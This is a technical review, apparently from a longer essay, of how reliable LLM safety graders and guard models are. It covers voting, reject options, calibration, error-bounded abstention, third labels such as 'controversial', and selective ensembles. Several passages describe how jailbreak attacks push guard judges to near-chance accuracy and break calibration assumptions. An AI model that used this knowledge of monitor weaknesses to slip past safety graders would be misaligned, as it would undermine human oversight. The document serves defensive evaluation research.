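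Yagubyan measured how many votes the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, needed at a temperature of 1 to match the majority verdict of all 50 trials per comparison. Yagubyan drew smaller random samples of these trials and took the majority of each. One trial matched the full majority 86.6% of the time. It took about three trials to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

These are averages over easy and hard tasks. On the 15 tasks with a minority share of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 trials were not enough to reach 95%. The paper's abstract misleadingly implies that 15 trials are enough for 95% on the hard tasks.

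These flip rates may overstate how often safety graders change their verdicts. The two answers appeared in random order, so the flip rate includes the effect of position bias, a judge's preference for the answer in a particular position. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of the 29 tasks. A grader that labels one reply at a time has no such bias. Yagubyan also deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which makes close calls more common.

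Yagubyan's "noise budget" overstates the effect on totals because many of the incorrect outcomes it counts would cancel out. It multiplies the average minority share of 13.6% by 100 questions to get about 14 incorrect outcomes per run, and Yagubyan argues that this could reverse the order of models up to 10 points apart. If the outcomes vary independently, however, the standard deviation of a model's score is at most about 3.4 points, and a 10-point gap would reverse in roughly 2% of runs.

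Voting makes a verdict more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. In tests by Peng and colleagues, most of the gain in accuracy came with the first three to five votes. On the coding tasks, one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did 0.6 points better with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points worse with nine. For about a fifth of the requirements, it gave the wrong answer in most of its nine runs. On these, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five 4.4%. A majority of nine was never right, because the researchers had used the same nine runs to identify the group.

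For a published rate, averaging the runs is better than taking a majority vote on each item. Wang points out that majority voting, unlike averaging, changes the expected score. If the 30 borderline responses in the example had q = 0.6, the average rate over many runs would be 5.6%. Taking the majority of 11 votes on each response would raise it to 6.5%, and with more votes it would approach 8%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because this can bias the total in the same way.

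With q = 0.5, as in the original example, voting doesn't change the rate's standard deviation, but averaging 11 runs reduces it from 0.55 to 0.17 points. If the pass mark were 5.3%, the model would pass in 71% of single runs and about 97% of 11-run averages. If the pass mark were 5%, exactly the expected rate, the model would still pass only 52% of the time.

A panel of different models can correct errors that one judge would keep repeating, provided that the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. With independent errors, it would have been right about 94% of the time. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

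k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth only 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 for a different panel of ten, which makes it worth about 3.5 votes. Among the most accurate judges in that study the correlation was 0.56, and mixing them with open-weight models gave the best majority votes. Neither study shows how strongly safety graders' errors correlate.

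Each additional vote takes another run, and most items don't need voting. Yagubyan suggests first running 5 to 10 trials to find the borderline comparisons, then 20 to 50 on those alone. For decisions such as a model's release, Yagubyan recommends 50 trials and an "uncertain" label for any item with a minority share above 20%. In the 29-task experiment, the label would have applied to eight tasks for each judge.

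## Rules for withholding a verdict that is doubtful or contested

Yagubyan's "uncertain" label goes to items whose outcome often changes between runs. But a grader can return the same verdict every time and still have good reason to withhold it. "Uncertain" can describe several different problems, and the locksmith reply could have any of them:

- The verdict is too likely to be wrong. If the grader is right about only 60% of replies like this one, its label is not much better than a guess.
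- The policy does not settle the case. It allows common knowledge and forbids a plan of action, and a general account of how locksmiths open cars has something of both. Two experts with all the facts could still disagree.
- Evidence is missing. The grader may not know whether the method works, or whether anyone could find it in a motoring guide.
- Repeated runs disagree.

The right remedy depends on why the verdict is in doubt. A stronger grader or a human reviewer may correct a wrong verdict. If the policy doesn't give an answer, neither will find one, and somebody has to rewrite the policy. A web search may supply a missing fact. Extra runs fix none of these problems because they only show which verdicts change.

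*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* similarly distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. A task is ambiguous if the instruction gives too little context to infer what the speaker wants, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Either can leave a question without a single correct answer.

### What it costs to withhold a verdict

A rule that lets a classifier withhold its verdict on some items is a reject option. The standard version, Chow's rule, derives the decision from the cost of each possible mistake. Let c_miss be the cost of labeling an unsafe item safe, c_false the cost of labeling a safe item unsafe, and c_w the cost of withholding, such as a reviewer's time. If p is the probability that the item is unsafe, the expected costs are

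cost of "safe" = p × c_miss

cost of "unsafe" = (1 − p) × c_false

cost of withholding = c_w

The grader chooses whichever is cheapest. "Safe" costs no more than withholding when p × c_miss ≤ c_w, and "unsafe" costs no more when (1 − p) × c_false ≤ c_w. Solving each for p gives the rule:

- "safe" if p ≤ c_w / c_miss
- "unsafe" if p ≥ 1 − c_w / c_false
- no verdict in between

Suppose the loss is 10 for a missed unsafe item, 2 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a withheld verdict. The lower threshold is then 0.5/10 = 0.05, and the upper threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

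| Probability of unsafe | Cost of "safe" | Cost of "unsafe" | Cost of withholding | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.94 | 0.5 | "safe" |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | withhold |
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | withhold |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | withhold |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | "unsafe" |

This band is centered on 0.40. A band of the same width centered on 0.5 would run from 0.15 to 0.85. The grader would then label an item at 0.10 safe, although the expected loss is twice that of withholding, and would withhold a verdict at 0.80, although "unsafe" has a lower expected loss.

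Without the option to withhold, the best threshold is the value of p at which both labels have the same expected loss. Here 10p equals 2(1 − p) at p = 1/6, where either label has an expected loss of about 1.67. Withholding is therefore worthwhile only if its loss is less than 1.67. At a loss of 1.5, the band for withholding shrinks to between 0.15 and 0.25.

Different users of the same grader should withhold different items. For a company that filters live messages, a miss may well be five times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator who only wants an accurate unsafe rate has no such reason to treat the two mistakes differently, because each changes the count by one. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the band is centered on 0.5.

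### Overconfident graders withhold too little

Chow's rule works only if p is calibrated. Suppose a guard is overconfident, and 12% of the items it scores at 0.03 are really unsafe. The guard still labels all these items safe, and the average loss is 1.2 per item instead of the expected 0.3. Withholding the verdicts would have reduced the loss to 0.5 per item.

Safety graders tend to be overconfident. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that guard models were overconfident in their predictions, and more so under jailbreak attacks and on responses from different models.

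*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured the same problem in judges that choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human preferences 72.4% of the time, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 21.7 percentage points. If the model was always overconfident, its confidence averaged about 94%. The gap was almost the same, 21.5 points, when the model was asked to state its confidence in words.

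Jung and colleagues got better estimates by simulating several annotators. They showed the judge a few choices by one human annotator and asked for its verdict, then repeated this with choices from four others. Averaging the five probabilities cut the calibration error to 9.5 points. The prompt changes each time, so this differs from running the judge five times on the same prompt.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for withholding. If 5% of a benchmark's items are unsafe, a grader that gives every item a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. The score also has to rank correct verdicts above wrong ones. One measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-4 Turbo, the simulated annotators raised AUROC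 only from 0.64 to 0.72, so wrong verdicts still often had higher confidence than correct ones.

### Setting a limit on wrong verdicts

An evaluator with some correctly labeled items can set the threshold without trusting the grader's probabilities at all. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a method that limits the error rate among accepted verdicts:

1. The evaluator runs the judge on a calibration set, a collection of items whose correct verdicts are known, and records each verdict with an uncertainty score.
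2. For each possible threshold, the evaluator counts how many verdicts the judge would accept and how many of those are wrong.
3. The evaluator calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate that would still produce so few mistakes at least 5% of the time.
4. The evaluator chooses the loosest threshold at which this bound stays within the error limit.

Suppose the limit is 10%. If the judge accepts 200 verdicts and 12 are wrong, the observed error rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 9.6%, so the threshold passes. With 13 wrong, the bound is just over 10% and the threshold fails. If 6 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is also 6%, but the bound is 11.5% because the sample is smaller.

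The method doesn't require the uncertainty score to be calibrated. A poor score lowers coverage, the share of items that receive a verdict, but the limit still holds.

Jung and colleagues show why the safety margin matters. They wanted judges to agree with human preferences on at least 85% of the conversations they judged in Chatbot Arena, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different calibration sets. When they accepted every verdict for which GPT-4 Turbo's uncalibrated confidence was above 0.85, they had verdicts for 95.2% of the items but met the target in only 0.1% of the trials. Choosing a threshold that met the target on the calibration set, without a margin, met it in 54.4% of the trials. Their own method, which uses an upper bound to add a margin, met it in 91.0%, slightly more than the guaranteed 90%.

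To save money, the method starts with a small, cheap judge and passes an item to a stronger one only if the first judge's confidence is too low. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the method withholds a verdict. Coverage with the upper bound was 63.2%. The three judges in this experiment are now old, but the procedure works with any judge.

### Looking for evidence before giving up

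Badshah and colleagues add a step for missing evidence. If the judge is too uncertain, the software searches the web and runs the judge again with the top three results. The judge withholds its verdict only if its second answer is also too uncertain, as measured against a separate threshold.

They tested this on factual questions rather than safety. The judge had to decide whether another model's answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer. The table shows the results when one small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers and also judged them, with an error limit of 20%:

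| Question set | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Coverage without search | Coverage with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% |

Without a search, the judge had to withhold nearly all its verdicts on three of the four sets, but searching recovered most of them. Badshah and colleagues caution that the judge may have been able to answer correctly without a search, but with too little confidence to meet the threshold. On TriviaQA and PopQA, the judge with search results was wrong less than 20% of the time, so it could accept every verdict and still meet the error limit. However, the judge's confidence fell after searching on 14% to 29% of the items.

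A 20% limit on wrong verdicts would be far too loose for most safety evaluations. If the true unsafe rate is around 5%, wrong verdicts could outnumber unsafe responses four to one. With a 5% limit, no combination of models reached more than 21% coverage on any question set, and many had zero coverage.

A search might help a safety grader judge the locksmith reply by showing whether the explanation is common knowledge. It couldn't reveal whether the user owns the car, and it wouldn't help with a vague policy.

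The guarantee has some gaps even on factual questions. Badshah and colleagues prove it for thresholds fixed in advance, but their main procedure tries many pairs of thresholds on the calibration set and keeps the pair with the highest coverage, so that pair's low error rate may be partly luck. They also report a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs. In their main tests, the average error rate stayed within the limit, but unlike Jung and colleagues' success rates, an average doesn't show how often single trials exceeded the limit.

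Another language model determined the correct verdicts in the calibration set by comparing each answer with reference answers. The guarantee therefore limits how often the judge disagrees with that model, not its actual error rate. When Badshah and colleagues instead required an answer to match a reference exactly, one judge's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero, because the stricter matching counted many of its correct verdicts as wrong. A safety evaluator would have the same problem if the annotators used for calibration read the policy unusually strictly.

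### Attacks can invalidate the guarantee

The main objection to these guarantees is that they assume the test items resemble the calibration set. Safety evaluations often break this assumption on purpose, because jailbreaks push a model into unusual responses. Badshah and colleagues note that any change of task, judge or tested model requires recalibration.

Jung and colleagues tried a mild version of such a change. They calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others, and still met their target in more than 90% of trials. But these were ordinary conversations, and nobody had tried to distort the responses.

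The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that attacks do much more damage. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. The AUROC here is the chance that a harmful response gets a higher harm score than a harmless one. When it is near 0.5, no threshold separates the two groups. Withholding verdicts on the middle scores wouldn't help either, because that works only if mistakes are concentrated there, and these are spread over the whole range.

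An evaluator that withholds verdicts only where a panel of judges disagrees may miss mistakes that the judges share. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. One judge assessed about 54% of the responses correctly overall, but only about 17% of those that the other three judges all got wrong.

These figures exaggerate how badly judges do on a normal mix, because people labeled only responses that another judge had flagged. But flagged responses are what make up an attack's reported success rate. The human labelers rated 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, which is 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to this count, but it also reports that the number of responses fell with each step up the harm scale, which is possible only if harmful ones were the minority.)

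A limit on the overall error rate can hide a high error rate among "unsafe" verdicts. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses. The judge correctly labels 9,900 refusals safe and flags the other 100, of which only 22 are harmful. Its overall error rate is 0.78%, which meets a 1% limit. Yet 78% of its "unsafe" verdicts are wrong, and it reports an unsafe rate of 1% when the true rate is 0.22%. Evaluators can prevent this by calculating separate error bounds for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts.

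Evaluators could also recalibrate for every attack and every tested model, but this takes a lot of human labeling. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, they need about 300 accepted verdicts with no mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has at least 105 labeled responses for each combination of attack and model. Even if a judge had been right about all 105, the upper bound on its error rate would be 2.8%. With judges as inaccurate as these, evaluators who recalibrated properly would probably have to withhold nearly every verdict. They would correctly learn not to rely on the judge, but they would have no unsafe rate to publish.

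### "Needs Caution" and "Controversial"

An uncertainty threshold can identify verdicts that are likely to be wrong, but it isn't designed to identify cases the policy leaves open. Some developers therefore add a third label to the training data.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia safety dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations. At least three people labeled each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. They could mark ambiguous items "Needs Caution" instead of calling them unsafe. A system can then block or allow these items, depending on how cautious it is meant to be. However, the guard models that Ghosh and colleagues trained on this data use majority-vote labels and output only "safe" or "unsafe", so they can't flag an item as doubtful.

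Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards that do have a third label. They label content "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or if different applications might disagree about it. The training data contained few such examples, so the developers created more:

1. They divided the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, they trained classifiers with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made some stricter than others.
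3. They had the strict and loose classifiers label the other half, and marked an example "controversial" if the two verdicts conflicted.
4. They swapped the halves and repeated the process.

They then used a larger model to correct some of the labeling errors. The report is inconsistent about the proportions, first describing extra safe examples as making a classifier more permissive, then describing the classifier with those extra examples as the strict one. The method works the same either way.

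In effect, the strict and loose classifiers put the threshold in two different places, and "controversial" covers the items in between. These items are close to the classifiers' own boundary, but they aren't necessarily the ones people argue about, as Gomez and colleagues found with their toxicity classifiers. Some of Qwen Team's conflicts may also come from chance in training rather than a difference in strictness. Training two classifiers on the same proportions and counting their conflicts would show how many.

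Most benchmarks have only two labels, so Qwen Team scores the guard in two ways. In strict mode, "controversial" counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. These are the F1 scores of the largest version on English prompts, with averages calculated from the individual scores:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
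| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Strict mode is 15 points better on Aegis and 14 points worse on ToxicChat. The guard gave the same answers both times, so the difference comes from the benchmarks, which use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. A single F1 score therefore partly measures whether the guard's developers chose the same policy as the benchmark.

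Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0, which it gets by picking the better mode for each benchmark. Someone using the guard on new content can't do this, because it requires knowing the correct labels. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival guard, PolyGuard-Qwen, in the same comparison.

The choice of mode matters less for replies, which are what most safety evaluations grade. *OpenGuardrails* reprints the same guard's scores on four sets of English replies. The two modes differ by 6.3 points on one set and by less than 2 on the others.

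*OpenGuardrails* also objects to the third label itself, arguing that "controversial" lumps all kinds of doubtful content together, so an operator has to accept all of it, reject all of it, or pay people to review it. A creative-writing site may want to allow political content, while a bank may worry mostly about leaked data and fraudulent advice. The platform instead lets operators choose the forbidden categories for each request, along with a numerical threshold.

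This objection comes from the makers of a competing product, and it is only partly right. Qwen3Guard names a category along with its verdict, so an operator's software could allow controversial political content and still block controversial content about violence. Operators can't adjust it more finely within a category, because it writes its label as text and provides no usable probability. But a numerical threshold has its own weakness, because a probability of 0.5 may mean either that the guard lacks information or that the policy supports both labels. Moving the threshold changes the label the guard has to choose but doesn't show which explanation is right.

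### What a forced choice hides

Human annotators face the same restriction when they must choose one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which more than one rating is reasonable. It compares forced choice, in which raters pick exactly one label, with response sets, in which raters select every label they consider reasonable.

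Suppose annotators who must choose one label split evenly on the locksmith reply. Half may be convinced that it is unsafe and half that it is safe, or all of them may think both labels are defensible and pick one at random. The forced choices would look the same in both cases, but the response sets would differ. In the first case, the evaluator has to decide whose view should count. In the second, the annotators already agree that the policy is unclear.

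An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, models how response sets turn into forced choices. It also allows for careless mistakes, but without them the two-label case is simple. Let a be the share of raters who consider only "unsafe" reasonable, b the share who consider both labels reasonable, and f the fraction of this second group who pick "unsafe" when they have to choose. Then

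share of forced choices for "unsafe" = a + f × b

Suppose 30% of raters accept only "unsafe", 30% accept only "safe" and 40% accept both. If raters must pick one label, and 90% of those who accept both pick "unsafe" out of caution, the forced share for "unsafe" is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 66%, and the majority label is "unsafe". A judge model could have the same distribution of response sets over many runs but pick "unsafe" only 10% of the time when both labels seem reasonable. Its forced share would be 34%, and its majority label would be "safe". A standard validation would count this as a mistake, although the judge and the raters differ only in which label they pick when both are acceptable.

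The opposite error could also occur if a second judge never accepted both labels as reasonable, but accepted only "unsafe" in 66% of its runs and only "safe" in the rest. Its forced choices would match the human ones perfectly, so a standard validation would rank it above the first judge even though it judges the item less accurately.

Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. In the largest gap they found, the judges that looked best under forced choice performed 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

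With response sets, evaluators still have to choose a rule for turning ratings into a decision, but the choice is explicit. In the example, 70% of raters consider "unsafe" a reasonable label, and 30% consider it the only reasonable one. A filter would block the reply if it required half the raters to consider "unsafe" reasonable, but not if it required half to rule out "safe".

If there are only two labels, annotators can be told to choose a "maybe" option whenever both seem reasonable, instead of filling in complete response sets. "Maybe" differs from "I don't know" because an annotator can be quite sure that the policy permits either label, and a judge model can have high confidence in the same conclusion.

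A confidence threshold finds some contested items, but not reliably. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments for each pair of answers from Chatbot Arena. On pairs where their method withheld a verdict, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the pairs it judged, so people mostly agreed even about the withheld pairs. The method's guarantee also doesn't account for disagreement, because a verdict counts as correct if it matches the majority, even when the annotators split three to two.

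## Whether withholding unstable verdicts makes results more reproducible

The rules described so far withhold a verdict because it may be wrong or because the policy doesn't settle the case. A rule can also target instability, by comparing several runs and giving a verdict only if enough of them agree. Whether this makes results more reproducible depends on what counts as a difference. If a reply gets "unsafe" in one run and "uncertain" in the next, the two results don't contradict each other, but the categories still differ.

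Researchers differ in how they count items on which a run withholds its verdict. Ayyagari counts a move from a win to a tie as a flip, just like a move from a win to a loss. Other studies exclude any item on which either run withheld its verdict. The same method can therefore appear to eliminate flips under the second convention but increase them under the first.

### A test for a clear majority

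Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, designed a rule for classifiers whose verdicts change with retraining:

1. The developer trains several versions of the classifier, changing only the random seed.
2. Each version votes on the item.
3. The software counts the votes for the two most popular labels and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this lopsided, in either direction. This is a two-sided binomial test.
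4. If that probability is no higher than a chosen limit, α, the group returns the majority label. Otherwise it withholds a verdict.

With ten versions and α = 0.05, a label needs at least nine votes. A fair coin would give a split of 9–1 or more extreme 2.1% of the time, which is below the 5% threshold, but it would give 8–2 or more extreme 10.9% of the time. Five versions can never pass, because a fair coin would give a unanimous vote 6.25% of the time, and groups of five withheld every verdict in the experiments. An evaluator could apply the same test to ten runs of a prompted judge.

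Black and colleagues prove two guarantees about the true majority, the label that would win if infinitely many versions voted. First, for any item, the group has at most an α chance of giving a verdict that differs from the true majority. This holds because a label with less than half of the long-run vote is no more likely to win by a lopsided margin than heads is in a series of fair coin flips.

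This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for close calls. If 51% of all possible versions would call an item unsafe, a group of ten reaches a verdict only about 2% of the time, and 42% of those verdicts are "safe", the minority view. The guarantee holds because the group rarely reaches a verdict, even though the verdicts it does reach are little better than chance.

The second guarantee covers two groups trained separately. If each group withholds its verdict on at most a share β of the items on average, the two groups give different results on at most a share 2(α + β) on average, even if a withheld verdict counts as different from "safe" or "unsafe". The groups can differ only if at least one of them withheld its verdict or missed the true majority. Each group has at most an α + β chance of doing either, and adding the two chances gives the limit.

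### Results on seven datasets

Black and colleagues tested the method on five tables of financial or medical data and two sets of images, none of which concerns safety or text. For each table, they trained 500 networks that differed only in their random seed, then repeatedly drew 24 groups of networks and compared every pair of groups. For the image sets, they used 200 networks and made fewer comparisons.

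The first two numeric columns show the share of test items on which at least one pair disagreed. The last two show the average share of items withheld at α = 0.05.

| Dataset | Single networks disagree | Plain majorities of ten disagree | Withheld, ten votes | Withheld, twenty votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 23.4% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Adult (income) | 8.7% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
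| Seizure | 6.0% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Warfarin dose | 9.8% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 6.1% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Colorectal tissue | 3.7% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

German Credit is the outlier, probably because it has only 1,000 records. On the other six datasets, groups of ten withheld between 2.6% and 5.9% of verdicts.

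With the vote test, no two groups gave conflicting verdicts on any item. The paper's abstract describes this as "zero inconsistently predicted points", but that figure counts only contradictions. Black and colleagues don't report how often one group gave a verdict and another withheld it.

On six of the seven datasets, the vote test withheld more verdicts than changed between groups under plain majority voting. On the income data, for example, the majority label differed between at least two of the 24 groups for only 3.1% of people, but the test withheld verdicts for 4.3%. So some of the withheld verdicts would have been stable anyway.

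However, the majority would have been right on only about half of the items where the vote test withheld a verdict. On the income data, a plain majority of ten was right 84.3% of the time, and the vote test gave a correct verdict on 82.0% of all items. The difference of 2.3 points is about half of the 4.3% withheld. On the other datasets, the majority would have been right on between 44% and 58% of the withheld items.

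The second guarantee doesn't ensure any improvement here. For the income data, it allows two groups to differ on up to 2 × (5% + 4.3%), or 18.6%, of items. Any two single networks differed on at most 8.7%, the share on which at least one pair disagreed. The guarantee's limit is higher than the single-network figure on all seven datasets. The true rate of category changes is probably well below the limit, but the published figures don't show whether it is below the rate for single networks.

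### Two thresholds instead of one

The noisy-score model shows why contradictions and category changes can move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 items have mean scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a grader's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. With one threshold at 0.5, two runs give different verdicts on about 56 items, all of them contradictions.

Now suppose the grader answers "uncertain" whenever the score is between 0.4 and 0.6. Two runs then contradict each other on an item only if its scores fall on opposite sides of that band, at least 0.2 apart. The typical gap between two scores is only 0.056, so the expected number of contradictions is 0.1 per comparison of the full test, or one in every ten comparisons on average.

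But the "uncertain" band has two edges, and items can cross either one between runs, just as they crossed the single threshold before. About 56 items cross the lower edge, moving between "safe" and "uncertain", and about 56 cross the upper edge. In total, about 113 items change category, twice as many as before. The grader also now gives a verdict on only about 800 of the 1,000 items.

A wider band doesn't help. With edges at 0.3 and 0.7, contradictions almost disappear, but there are still 113 category changes, and the grader withholds 400 verdicts instead of 200.

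How much a category change matters depends on what happens to uncertain items. If a human reviews all of them, a change mostly affects the reviewer's workload, whereas a contradiction could mean the same reply is released one week and blocked the next. But if the software treats "uncertain" as "unsafe", the lower edge becomes an ordinary threshold between safe and unsafe, and two runs again contradict each other on 56 items.

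### The same trade-off with votes

A vote test can also give unstable results when an item's expected vote count is close to the number required. Suppose a grader calls an item unsafe in 90% of its runs. Two single runs disagree about it 18% of the time. A test that requires nine of ten votes for a verdict returns "unsafe" 74% of the time and withholds a verdict the other 26%. Two such tests therefore give different results 39% of the time (2 × 0.736 × 0.264), more than twice as often as two single runs.

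The table shows the same calculation for other items. Contradictions between two tests are below 0.03% in every row.

| Unsafe share q | Two single runs disagree | Ten-vote test withholds | Two ten-vote tests give different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 98% | 4% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 95% | 9% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 85% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 62% | 47% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 26% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 9% | 16% |
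| 0.98 | 4% | 2% | 3% |

The test helps most with items whose verdicts split evenly between safe and unsafe. These items have the least reproducible verdicts in single runs, but the test reliably labels them uncertain. However, it makes items with a fairly clear majority less stable. Their category changes more often when the share of unsafe verdicts is between about 0.75 and 0.975, or between about 0.025 and 0.25.

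Instead of using the ten-vote test, an evaluator could run each item eleven times and take the majority verdict. At q = 0.9, two such majorities disagree only 0.06% of the time, against 39% for two vote tests. For the 1,000 evenly spread items, two single runs would differ on 56 items, two ten-vote tests on about 52, and two eleven-vote majorities on about 21. The majority is therefore better for an evaluator who wants the fewest changes of any kind, but the vote test is better if the evaluator needs to avoid contradictions and can accept missing verdicts.

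More votes make the test more stable at q = 0.9. With twenty votes, the test requires 15 to agree. An item with q = 0.9 falls short only 1% of the time, so two tests give different results about 2% of the time. But an item with q = 0.75 is now at the threshold, and two tests of it give different results 47% of the time. As the number of votes grows, the thresholds move toward an even split and the unstable zone around each one narrows, so fewer items fall into it.

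### When a third label reduces both kinds of change

The number of items that cross a threshold is proportional to how many items have scores close to it. Provided that the noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the width of the band, the third label therefore reduces category changes if

density at the lower edge + density at the upper edge < density at the old threshold

where density means the number of items per unit of score. With evenly spread items, all three densities are equal, and the changes double. The third label helps when many items sit in the middle of the band and few sit at its edges.

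The earlier example of 500 responses is such a case. Thirty resembled the locksmith reply and had a mean score exactly on the threshold, while the rest were clear. With two labels, two runs give different verdicts on 15 responses. With an "uncertain" band from 0.4 to 0.6 and noise of 0.05, each of the 30 is labeled "uncertain" about 95% of the time, and two runs differ on fewer than three responses.

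If each of the 30 responses had a mean score of 0.6 instead, the band would make the results less reproducible. With two labels, the grader would call each response unsafe 98% of the time, and two runs would differ on about one. With the band, the mean scores would be at its upper edge, and two runs would differ on 15.

Before adopting a band, an evaluator can check this by grading a sample of replies and looking at the distribution of scores. The band's edges should fall where few replies score. This can conflict with Chow's rule, which sets the edges according to how serious mistakes are. In the example used for that rule, the lower threshold was 0.05. If most replies on a benchmark are plain refusals with scores near zero, an edge at 0.05 could fall among many clear cases. An edge that works on one benchmark may also fail when a new kind of attack produces replies with different scores.

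Freezing the group also removes the changes at the edges, as it does for a single guard. If a developer publishes all ten trained versions and the voting rule, everyone who uses them will withhold the same verdicts until someone retrains the group.

### How many verdicts a stricter rule withholds

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models and measured self-consistency, the chance that two models from the same training process agree about an item. They withheld the prediction if self-consistency was below 0.75. By their formula, at least 87 of the 101 models have to agree for a prediction to be given.

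This is much stricter than the vote test, which would accept 61 votes out of 101 at α = 0.05, because the vote test checks whether the evaluator knows which label most models would choose, while Cooper and colleagues' rule checks whether a single model's prediction would have been largely arbitrary. If 70% of models agree on an item, it will pass the vote test with enough votes, but it will fail Cooper and colleagues' rule however many votes are collected.

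Each model learned from a random resample of the training data, so the models differ because of both the data and chance in training. This instability is likely to be higher than it would be if the models were retrained on identical data.

On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the rule would withhold almost half of all predictions from random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The results were better on an older census dataset used to predict income. Single models were wrong 17% of the time. The error rate was 8% on the predictions the rule accepted and close to 40% on those it withheld. These figures imply that it withheld roughly a quarter of predictions. About 60% of the withheld predictions would have been right, so avoiding the errors also meant losing many correct answers.

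To withhold fewer predictions, Cooper and colleagues replaced each of the 101 voters with a majority vote of many models. The new voters agreed more often, so the rule accepted more predictions, but the error rate on the accepted ones rose to 14%. Some of the extra predictions were for items on which the underlying models were nearly evenly split, and the majority votes had hidden that disagreement.

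The rule also withheld more predictions for men than for women in the census data, although such differences were rare in the other datasets. A safety grader could have a similar problem if it withheld most of its verdicts on a few hazard categories, because its unsafe rate would then provide little information about those categories.

Cooper and colleagues prove that withholding predictions raises self-consistency. This is partly true by construction, since removing the least consistent items raises the average. Their measure covers only the accepted predictions, so it doesn't show whether a second set of 101 models would withhold predictions on the same items.

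### Unanimous votes on medical images

The most direct evidence on that last point comes from medicine. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 models, 50 for each combination of four network designs and five types of medical image. The 50 models in each set differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. A group of two, five or ten of these models gave a diagnosis only if all its members agreed.

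In 18 of the 20 combinations of design and image type, a group of ten models was more stable than a single model. With the ResNet50 design, two single models agreed on 95.9% of abdominal scans, and when a group of ten gave a diagnosis, a second group gave the same one 97.5% of the time. The exceptions were two designs on breast ultrasound, a dataset with only 546 training images, where ResNet50's agreement fell from 90.0% for single models to 87.9% for groups.

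The missing 12% for breast ultrasound must be almost entirely images on which the second group withheld its diagnosis. There are only two labels, and even if the underlying models are evenly split, the chance that two unanimous groups of ten contradict each other is at most about one in 500,000. Lockfisch and colleagues call their figures conservative because they can't assess stability on images with withheld diagnoses, which fits this reading.

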